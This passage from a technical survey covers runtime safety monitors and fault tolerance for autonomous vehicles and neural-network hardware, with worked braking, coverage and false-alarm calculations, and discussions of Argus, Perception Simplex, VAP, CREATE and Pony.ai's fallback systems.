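Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 6 m/s². As in the earlier timing example, the monitor needs 0.2 seconds to detect the problem and the car needs 0.3 seconds to begin its response. The distance required is

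*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*) = 20 × 0.5 + 400 / 12 = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres.

The simple controller can prevent the collision only if the obstacle is at least 43.3 metres away when the monitor starts to react. At 30 checks per second, the car moves 0.7 metres between checks, so the limit should be 44 metres.

If the monitor starts to react at 40 metres, the car has 30 metres left when it begins to brake, and it hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 6 × 30) = 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h. A monitor that reacts this late cannot prevent the collision, even if it detects every fault.

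In *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, Biondi, Nesti and colleagues propose an optional simulator that predicts the effects of the network's commands. An early warning from the simulator might let the simple controller continue driving when a later one might force it to stop. The simulator needs another copy of the network and an accurate model of the vehicle and its surroundings. Such a model can be very difficult to build for complex environments.

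### Argus

In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a takeover system for end-to-end driving, where a single model turns sensor data into a planned path. Argus checks each path for collisions, failures to stop at a red light or stop sign, and stalling in a dangerous place. It predicts the movements of the car and nearby road users over the next three seconds and enlarges their outlines to allow for errors. It records a hazard if the outlines overlap and the predicted collision is not moving further into the future.

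With the settings that worked best for one of the models, Argus takes over after about four hazards in five checks. It then plans a route around stationary obstacles and chooses a speed that keeps a safe distance from everything in its path. It returns control after 20 consecutive checks without a hazard.

The team tested three driving models in CARLA on 220 short routes with hazards such as pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars. The next table shows the share of routes completed in time without a violation.

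| Driving model | Alone | With Argus | With Argus and perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% | 38.6% |
| UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% | 52.3% |
| VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% | 44.6% |

Argus at least doubled the success rate in every case, but more than 60% of the routes still failed when it used real perception. Collisions fell by about half, to between four and five per kilometre on these deliberately difficult routes. The headline 150% increase in driving score gives too favourable an impression because it averages a 54% gain on the short routes with a 247% gain on 20 long ones. On the long routes, scores rose from below 1 to about 2 out of 100, and no car finished successfully.

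Argus detected about 94% of the situations that needed a takeover, but about 36% of its takeovers were unnecessary. Its checks took an average of 365 milliseconds, nearly all spent turning camera images into a map of the surroundings. In the braking example, that delay alone would increase the required distance from 43.3 to 46.6 metres. If Argus had to wait for four such results in a row, the car would travel about 29 metres before the takeover. The planned speeds also depend on braking at up to 20 m/s², roughly twice what an ordinary car can achieve on a dry road.

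The tests included no computing-hardware faults, and Wang and colleagues exclude sensor faults and control delays. Argus might still catch a dangerous path caused by a corrupted weight in the driving model, because it processes the camera images separately. But if the driving model and Argus run on the same damaged GPU, the fault could corrupt both the path and the check.

### How researchers evaluate these monitors

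Ferreira and colleagues write in their survey that a monitor should keep the system out of dangerous states, leave it available for normal work, and run within its time and hardware limits. They argue for measuring whether a monitor recognises wrong predictions. Many researchers test only whether it recognises unfamiliar images, but a network can handle some of those correctly and fail on familiar ones.

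The survey also recommends testing the whole system and cites a study in which simulated driving revealed safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed. Researchers can run the same scenario with and without the monitor, then count the accidents it prevents and its unnecessary interventions.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) evaluates monitors with three measures. *Safety gain* is the danger the monitor removes, *residual hazard* is the danger that remains, and *availability cost* is the loss of normal performance.

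*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to a network that helps aircraft land. The network made errors on about 20% of the test images. Three types of monitor together rejected about half of these errors, at an availability cost of about 0.3. If 0.3 is also a share of all images, the monitors rejected about three correct results for every error.

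The threats in the LAAS survey all come from the network's input and include unknown objects, bad weather, camera defects and attacks. The survey does not cover faults in the computer that runs the network, so a good score on these tests is not evidence that a monitor detects such faults. An engineer can use the same measures for these faults by running each scenario with and without an injected fault, and in each case with and without the monitor. The runs with a fault give the safety gain, and the fault-free runs give the availability cost.

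### When the checker receives the same wrong data

The most serious objection to these monitors is that a checker may share the error it is supposed to catch. Suppose a corrupted weight makes the detector miss a pedestrian, and the checker calculates the stopping distance from the detector's object list. The list shows an empty road, so the checker approves the path. Buerkle and colleagues note that formal driving rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also depend on correct perception. OpenPilot's planner alert had a similar weakness, since it missed wrong paths that looked plausible.

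One response is to have the checker detect obstacles separately from the main detector. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a geometric algorithm that groups lidar points into obstacles without a neural network. If the algorithm finds an obstacle that the main detector has missed and the car is on course to hit it, the car takes corrective action. The algorithm needed only 40 milliseconds per scan on one processor core of an embedded computer.

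The advantage of such a simple algorithm is that engineers can work out in advance what it will detect. In a simplified example, Bansal and colleagues assume that it always finds an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *ax* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the lidar. If *a* were 0.002 and *b* were 0.02 metres, the algorithm would detect a 10-centimetre obstacle up to 40 metres away. With the reaction time and braking from the earlier example, the car could then travel safely at up to 19 m/s, or 69 km/h.

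Ferreira and colleagues doubt that simple distance measurements are enough for a car. An emergency braking system may need to stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle, so stopping for every obstacle would make the car much less useful. Bansal and colleagues argue that avoiding a collision does not require knowing what an obstacle is. They limit unnecessary stops by reacting only to obstacles that the car could hit before it can stop. Both positions are reasonable, because a car can justify emergency braking without classifying the obstacle but can't drive smoothly through traffic that way.

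Separate sensing does not help if one damaged processor corrupts both the detector and the checker. Buerkle and colleagues therefore designed their monitor to be light enough to run on a separate, safety-certified computer. Biondi and colleagues run the simple controller in a protected part of the system, with its own access to basic sensors and sole control of the steering and brakes. This isolates the controller from software crashes and attacks on the network, but both parts of the system share a computing platform, so some hardware faults could affect both.

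| Checker's input | Checker's computer | Weight fault hides a pedestrian | Damaged main processor hides a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main object list | Shared | Missed | Missed |
| Main object list | Separate | Missed | Missed |
| Own sensor | Shared | Caught within the sensor's range | May be missed |
| Own sensor | Separate | Caught within the sensor's range | Caught within the sensor's range |

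Independent sensing matters more than independent hardware for catching missed objects, because even a fault-free computer cannot detect a pedestrian who is absent from its input. A vehicle that must tolerate permanent processor damage needs both independent sensing and independent hardware.

Most of the evidence for these designs comes from introducing wrong outputs rather than hardware faults. Buerkle and colleagues changed the positions and speeds of objects. Bansal and colleagues simulated missed obstacles and assumed that data always arrives on time and without loss, which a failing computer cannot guarantee. An engineer can directly test whether a checker is independent of the main computer by injecting faults into that computer while replaying recorded sensor data. An independent checker should produce the same obstacle list with and without the fault.

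## Combining the monitors and responding to alarms

Ranjbar and colleagues point out that protecting each layer as if the others offered no protection takes too much power, chip area and time for most embedded systems. An engineer therefore has to decide which parts of the vehicle get the most demanding protections. The engineer also has to decide what the vehicle should do when a monitor raises an alarm.

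### Where to spend the protection

Wan, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *VAP*, looked for the most vulnerable parts of Autoware, an open-source driving system. They flipped bits in the CPU and GPU and counted how often the vehicle's final output changed. The most sensitive parts were two small steps that filter the driving command and pass it on, where 71% and 80% of faults changed the output. Faults in perception and localization (working out where the vehicle is) changed it far less often. Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues found the same order of sensitivity in a drone experiment, reported in *Analyzing and Improving Resilience and Robustness of Autonomous Systems*.

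The sensitive steps are also quick, each taking less than 0.1 milliseconds compared with 42 milliseconds for camera detection, so duplicating them adds almost no overhead. The design, called vulnerability-adaptive protection (VAP), uses software to check the outputs of sensing, perception and localization for sudden jumps. It runs planning and control on duplicated processor cores and repeats a step if it detects a fault.

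| Protection | Faults that change the output | Delay | Distance needed to avoid an object | Extra computing energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 164 ms | 5.00 m | None |
| Software check everywhere | 24.2% | 245 ms | 5.47 m | 33% |
| Every program run twice | 11.7% | 347 ms | 6.05 m | 75% |
| Three computers | 0% | 164 ms | 5.00 m | 170% |
| Checkpoints everywhere | 0% | 610 ms | 7.56 m | 92% |
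| VAP | 0% | 173 ms | 5.05 m | 4% |

The software check did badly on its own because of false alarms. Planning and control commands often change suddenly for good reasons. When they did, the check replaced a correct value with an average of earlier ones or repeated the calculation. In one module, false alarms caused 97% of the remaining failures, and repeating calculations increased planning time from 35 to 106 milliseconds.

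The test vehicle travelled at only 20 km/h. At 100 km/h, VAP's extra 9 milliseconds would add 25 centimetres to the stopping distance, and the checkpoints would add 12 metres.

The team also simulated a drone, where VAP cut mission failures from 12.2% to zero while using 0.7% more energy per flight. Using three computers also eliminated failures but took 5% more energy. The effect of the extra hardware depends heavily on the aircraft. Hsiao and colleagues estimated that tripling the hardware would nearly double the time a small commercial drone needs to complete a flight.

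VAP's 0% result is not enough to show that it satisfies ASIL D. No finite test can show a rate of exactly zero, and ASIL D limits failures per hour, which also depend on how often faults occur. The experiment covered only brief bit flips in the processor, under the assumption that ECC protects the memory. A corrupted weight lasts much longer, so a perception network that tolerates brief faults may still need strong protection for its weights.

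The percentages are better for setting priorities than for estimating risk. If the number of particle strikes during a step is proportional to its running time, camera detection would be struck at least 420 times as often as the most sensitive control step. It would then cause as many wrong outputs as the control step even if only 0.2% of its faults had an effect. But duplicating camera detection would also take at least 420 times as long, so running time cancels out of the comparison, and duplicating the control step still gives more protection per millisecond of added computation.

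### A fragile planner and a robust controller

*CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports a different order in JARVIS-1, an AI agent that plays Minecraft. Its planner is a language model that breaks a task, such as making a stone pickaxe, into smaller ones. Its controller is a much smaller network that chooses each movement. The team wanted to save energy by lowering the chip's voltage. This causes timing errors, which they simulated by flipping random bits in the results of matrix multiplications. The planner's success rate collapsed at about two errors per 100 million bits, and the controller's at about one per 10,000 bits.

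Part of this gap probably comes from the planner's size, since it does 52 times as much arithmetic each time it runs. The planner also has less chance to recover, because one bad plan can misdirect hundreds of movements, whereas the controller can correct a bad movement at the next step. The planner's activations also include a few very large values, and an error in one of them can distort the normalization of a whole layer. In one example, a single fault moved a layer's mean from 5.36 to 9.93.

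The two results are compatible because the teams defined failure differently. Wan and colleagues counted every change in the final command, and no step after control can stop an error from reaching that command. Xie and colleagues counted unfinished tasks, so a wrong movement did not count as a failure if the agent recovered. A car on a motorway has much less time to recover than a character in Minecraft. An engineer should therefore determine the order of priority by testing the actual system, using the hazards that matter for it.

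CREATE combines protections at two levels. In the chip, a comparator below each column of multipliers sets results outside the normal range to zero, which adds only 0.08% to the chip's area. In the planner, a fixed matrix spreads the very large activations over many smaller ones. The smallest such matrix is

(1/√2) × [[1, 1], [1, −1]],

which turns the activations (10, 0) into (7.1, 7.1). The engineers build this rotation into the weights beforehand and reverse it in the next layer, so the network's output stays the same and the chip does no extra work.

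At 0.75 volts instead of the normal 0.9, the unprotected agent almost always failed. Averaged over eight tasks, the comparators alone restored 71% of the error-free success rate, and adding the rotation raised this to 97%. A third measure lowers the controller's voltage further whenever the next movement is not critical. Together, the three measures cut the energy used for computation by 40.6% without reducing the success rate.

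That saving uses up the tolerance the protections create, because the chip runs closer to failure. In a car, keeping the normal voltage would be safer because it leaves that tolerance for accidental faults. The comparators should also log each value they set to zero; otherwise, a worn circuit could go unnoticed.

### Coverage arithmetic

The rise from 71% to 97% is some of the best available evidence on how two protections work together. Rotation recovered 26 of the 29 percentage points still missing with the comparators alone, or about 90%. It might recover a smaller share without the comparators, because it also allows them to use tighter limits. The team did not report results for rotation alone in that comparison.

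How many faults any pair of monitors catches depends on how much their misses overlap. Suppose each catches 90% of harmful faults. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful faults get past both, so together they catch 99%. If they miss the same faults, together they catch only 90%.

Most pairs lie somewhere between. If the monitors' miss rates are *m*₁ and *m*₂ and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

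*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

For two monitors with 90% coverage, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation between misses | Combined coverage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 98.1% |
| 0.3 | 96.3% |
| 1 | 90.0% |

The camera detector in the earlier budget needs 98.3%, so even a correlation of 0.1 would be too high.

Two monitors often miss the same faults because they cover the same type of fault. Suppose 90% of harmful faults are corrupted weights and 10% come from a damaged multiplier. ECC memory and a checksum over the stored weights might each catch every corrupted weight, but neither can detect errors from the multiplier, so using both gives the same 90% coverage as using one. Replacing one of them with a checksum on the matrix multiplication would help far more than improving either.

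### Testing for shared blind spots

To measure how many faults two monitors both catch, the engineer tests them on the same injected faults and records their alarms separately. Automatic repairs should be off during this test, because a monitor that clamps an extreme value may hide the fault from the next monitor. A second run with repairs on shows how the complete system behaves.

The following invented results are for 1,000 harmful faults.

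| | Output monitor raises an alarm | Output monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Range monitor raises an alarm** | 840 | 60 |
| **Range monitor misses** | 60 | 40 |

Each monitor catches 900 of 1,000 faults. If their misses were independent, about 10 faults would escape both, but 40 do, so the combined coverage is 96% instead of 99%.

If 3% of random faults are harmful, finding 1,000 harmful ones takes about 33,000 injections. Even that many may not be enough, because ten joint misses in 1,000 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 1.8%, slightly above the 1.7% that the camera detector's budget allows.

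The engineer should then examine each of the 40 faults and note its layer, bit and effect on the output. Some are likely to be faults that shrink activations, because the range monitor misses these and the output still looks consistent over time if the fault hides a pedestrian in every frame. A separate lidar check might catch these faults even if tightening either existing monitor does not.

### The false-alarm problem

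A second monitor also adds its own false alarms. For example, a monitor that raises a false alarm on 0.2% of fault-free frames would raise 216 an hour at 30 frames per second, or about one every 17 seconds.

Real errors are much rarer. At the camera detector's rate of 60 FIT, there would be about 3.6 billion false alarms for each silent corruption. The defective processors in Google's tests had a median of one error every 51 days of operation, and even at that rate there would be about 264,000 false alarms per error.

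Published precision figures can hide this problem because test data contain far more faults than normal driving does. If *p* is the share of frames with a harmful fault, *c* the monitor's coverage and *f* its false alarm rate, then

precision = *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With 98% coverage and a false alarm rate of 0.2%, precision depends almost entirely on how common faults are:

| Frames with a harmful fault | Alarms that are correct |
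|---|---|
| Half | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.7% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0005% |

The quantile monitor's high precision is therefore a poor guide to how often it would disturb a driver. The false alarm rate is a better guide, provided the fault-free test frames resemble normal driving.

One remedy is to act only when both monitors raise an alarm, but in the invented test that would reduce coverage to 84%. Another is to wait for alarms on three successive frames. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them from 216 an hour to about one every 1,200 hours. But a strange object can cause alarms for as long as it is in view. If each false alarm had a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame, three in a row would still occur 54 times an hour.

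Some monitors avoid false alarms by design. *In-Situ Hardware Error Detection Using Specification-Derived Petri Net Models* (2025) describes detectors derived from an accelerator's specification. They use a Petri net, which is a diagram of the steps a system may take and the conditions for each one. Error-free hardware takes only permitted steps, so it never triggers an alarm. This approach suits circuits that control the order of operations, but it can miss a wrong number in a correct sequence of steps.

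False alarms can also cause accidents. On 28 October 2021, a Pony.ai test car in Fremont, California, shut down its driving system after a check of its position treated a tiny rounding difference as a wrong location, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022). Less than two and a half seconds later, the car hit a street sign on the median. Nobody was hurt, and Pony.ai corrected the code that evening. A looser tolerance would have prevented the alarm, but shutting down the driving system of a moving car was also a poor response.

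### A ladder of responses

A better response starts with steps that do little harm if the alarm is false. Repeating a frame takes 33 milliseconds, so 216 repeats an hour would use about 7 seconds, or 0.2% of the computing time. Stopping the car even once an hour would make it unusable and create new dangers.

The early steps also help find the cause. The times below are illustrative and are based on a detector with 100 megabytes of weights and a second computer that is already running.

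| Step | Time | If the alarm stops | If the alarm continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | 33 ms | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Run the frame again | 33 ms | Probably a transient fault | Odd input, weight fault or permanent damage |
| Check the weights | 10 ms | Not applicable | A mismatch means a weight fault |
| Reload the weights and run again | 83 ms | The weight fault is repaired | Odd input or permanent damage |
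| Compare with the second computer | 20 ms | The main computer is probably damaged | Probably an odd input |

In the last row, the alarm stops if the second computer's result for the same frame passes the monitor's check. If that result triggers the same alarm, the input is the more likely cause, provided the second computer loaded its weights from a separate clean copy.

The steps take 179 milliseconds in total, which just fits within the 200 milliseconds that the earlier timing example allows before the car must begin its safe response. The car can skip the reload whenever the checksum is correct, which saves 83 milliseconds. A network with 2 gigabytes of weights would take about a second to reload at the same speed, so the car should switch computers first and repair the weights afterwards.

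When an alarm stops after a rerun, a transient fault is the most likely cause, but an intermittent defect can also disappear and return later. The system should therefore keep a permanent count of these events. Even at a transient fault rate of 2,000 FIT, a car driven one hour a day would have only about a one in four million chance of two such faults in a year. Roughly one chip per thousand was defective in the data-centre fleets, so a defective chip is a much more likely explanation for two alarms. After the second alarm, the system should move safety-critical work off that chip, even though both alarms stopped after a rerun.

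If an unusual input caused the alarm, switching computers doesn't help because the second one receives the same input. The car should instead enter what engineers call a degraded mode, in which it slows down, leaves larger gaps and relies more on its other sensors. It should also use this mode after a successful switch, because it no longer has a spare computer. In a Pony.ai patent application, described in Verdict's *Pony.ai files patent for automated vehicle safety response measures*, the second computer drives for only a limited time before the vehicle stops.

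### Minimal-risk manoeuvres

When the car cannot safely continue its trip, it performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre. It might drive to the next exit, pull over or stop in its lane. The best choice depends on which parts still work and on the traffic. Pony.ai's page *Our Technology* warns that stopping in an active lane can lead to rear-end crashes.

These manoeuvres all take time. Braking from 100 km/h at a comfortable 3 m/s² takes about nine seconds and 129 metres, and pulling over usually takes longer. The backup therefore needs working sensors, steering, brakes and power throughout. A saved path might be enough to stop on an empty road, but it can't account for a car that pulls in front.

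Pony.ai has three levels of fallback, which chief executive Jun Peng describes in an interview summarised in Sina's *彭军详解三级冗余应急机制* (2026). He puts the chance of a problem with the main system at one in 10,000. If one occurs, a completely independent second system looks for a safe place to pull over. If the second system also fails, which Peng gives a one-in-a-million chance, a third stops the car within its lane.

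These company figures mean little without a time period. Suppose the first system fails at a rate of 10^−4 per hour, and the second has a one-in-a-million chance of failing when the car needs it. If the failures are independent, both would fail at a rate of 10^−4 × 10^−6 = 10^−10 per hour, or 0.1 FIT. If one in a million is instead the hourly chance that both fail, the rate is 1,000 FIT, a hundred times the ASIL D limit, although the third system might still prevent harm.

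Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the main unit has three Nvidia Orin X chips and that a fourth is reserved as a backup. The backup therefore has a quarter of the total computing power and presumably runs simpler software. According to Automotive World, the backup can still drive the vehicle through an intersection and pull over if the main system loses power or its connection to the chassis. But all four chips are the same type, so they could share a design flaw.

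Pony.ai's list of redundancies includes different algorithms for the main and backup systems and a comparison of their planned paths. Unlike a heartbeat, that comparison could reveal a wrong result delivered on time. Waymo's description of its onboard computer does not address this problem. Pony.ai has not published the share of injected faults that the comparison catches.

PlusAI, which develops self-driving trucks, uses a second computer that monitors the main one and can bring the truck to a stop. The second computer has its own cameras but shares radar with the main one. A radar fault could therefore affect both systems, even if the computers themselves are fully separate.

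### Faults in the monitors themselves

At 10,000 FIT, a backup has less than a one in ten million chance of failing during a 30-second pull-over. The backup, or the monitor that should activate it, is much more likely to have failed unnoticed months earlier. A monitor that raises constant false alarms attracts attention, but one that has stopped working looks the same as one that has found no faults. The latent fault metric exists to limit such hidden failures.

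Regular tests shorten how long a monitor can stay broken unnoticed. If the monitor fails at a rate λ and the system tests it every *T* hours, it is broken for an average fraction λ*T*/2 of the time. For example, a robotaxi might run 16 hours a day for ten years, with a monitor that fails at 1,000 FIT and is meant to catch silent corruption that occurs at 60 FIT.

| Test interval | Share of time broken | Corruption missed as a result |
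|---|---|---|
| Never, over ten years | 2.9% | 1.8 FIT |
| Once a year | 0.29% | 0.18 FIT |
| Once a day | 0.0008% | 0.0005 FIT |

Without tests, the failure rate due to a broken monitor would by itself exceed the camera detector's allotment of 1 FIT. A daily test makes this contribution negligible, but only for failures the test can find. The test should feed the monitor a known bad value, then check that the alarm reaches the component that selects the backup. Testing only the comparator would miss a broken connection between it and that component.

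*Silent Blindness* (2026) examines a similar problem in hardware that detects malicious software, where a fault can make the detector miss threats without warning. The method sets aside a fixed amount of chip area to protect the detector. It first adds error correction to selected circuits, then uses the remaining area for error detection in the circuits where it provides the most benefit per unit of area. It ends by injecting faults to check the result, because the predicted benefit may be wrong.

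The paper's experiments did not cover faults in the stored examples that some of the detectors use for comparison, although it calls these probably the most serious faults it did not measure. Monitors for neural networks are also vulnerable to faults in their stored data if they rely on stored limits or reference statistics. A fault-injection campaign that corrupts only the network will not reveal this weakness, so the engineer should also corrupt the monitor's limits, counters and program.

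The monitor should have its own power supply and clock, and its reference values should be stored in a different memory from the network's weights. Otherwise, a voltage dip could corrupt the network and disable the monitor at the same time, or one faulty address line could corrupt both the weights and their checksum. The component that chooses between the computers needs the same care because it can give control to the wrong one.

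### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor should ask for raw counts as well as percentages. "99% coverage" could mean 99 of 100 hand-picked faults or 9,900 of 10,000 random ones, and the assessor needs the counts to calculate the uncertainty. The developer should also list the missed faults, so that the assessor can see whether they cluster in one layer, circuit or traffic situation.

| Evidence | What to check |
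|---|---|
| Fault model and expected rates | It includes permanent and intermittent faults, and covers logic as well as memory |
| Injection results for each fault type | Random and searched faults are separate, and the definition of a harmful fault came before the test |
| Results for all monitors on the same faults | The joint misses are counted, not calculated by assuming independence |
| False alarms in fault-free driving | The developer gives the number of hours and says which response each alarm caused |
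| Time from fault to response | The slowest cases fit the available interval on the vehicle's own computer under full load |
| Closed-loop tests of the fallback | They include a switch in mid-turn, loss of main power and a fault during the manoeuvre |
| List of shared parts | It covers power, cooling, clocks, memory, sensors, software and the file that holds the weights |
| Tests of the monitors | They cover the whole path from a bad value to the vehicle's response, at a stated interval |
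| Software and model versions | The tests used the same weights, number format and limits as the vehicles on the road |
| Records from the fleet | They include corrected errors, alarms that stopped after a rerun, and every switch to a backup |
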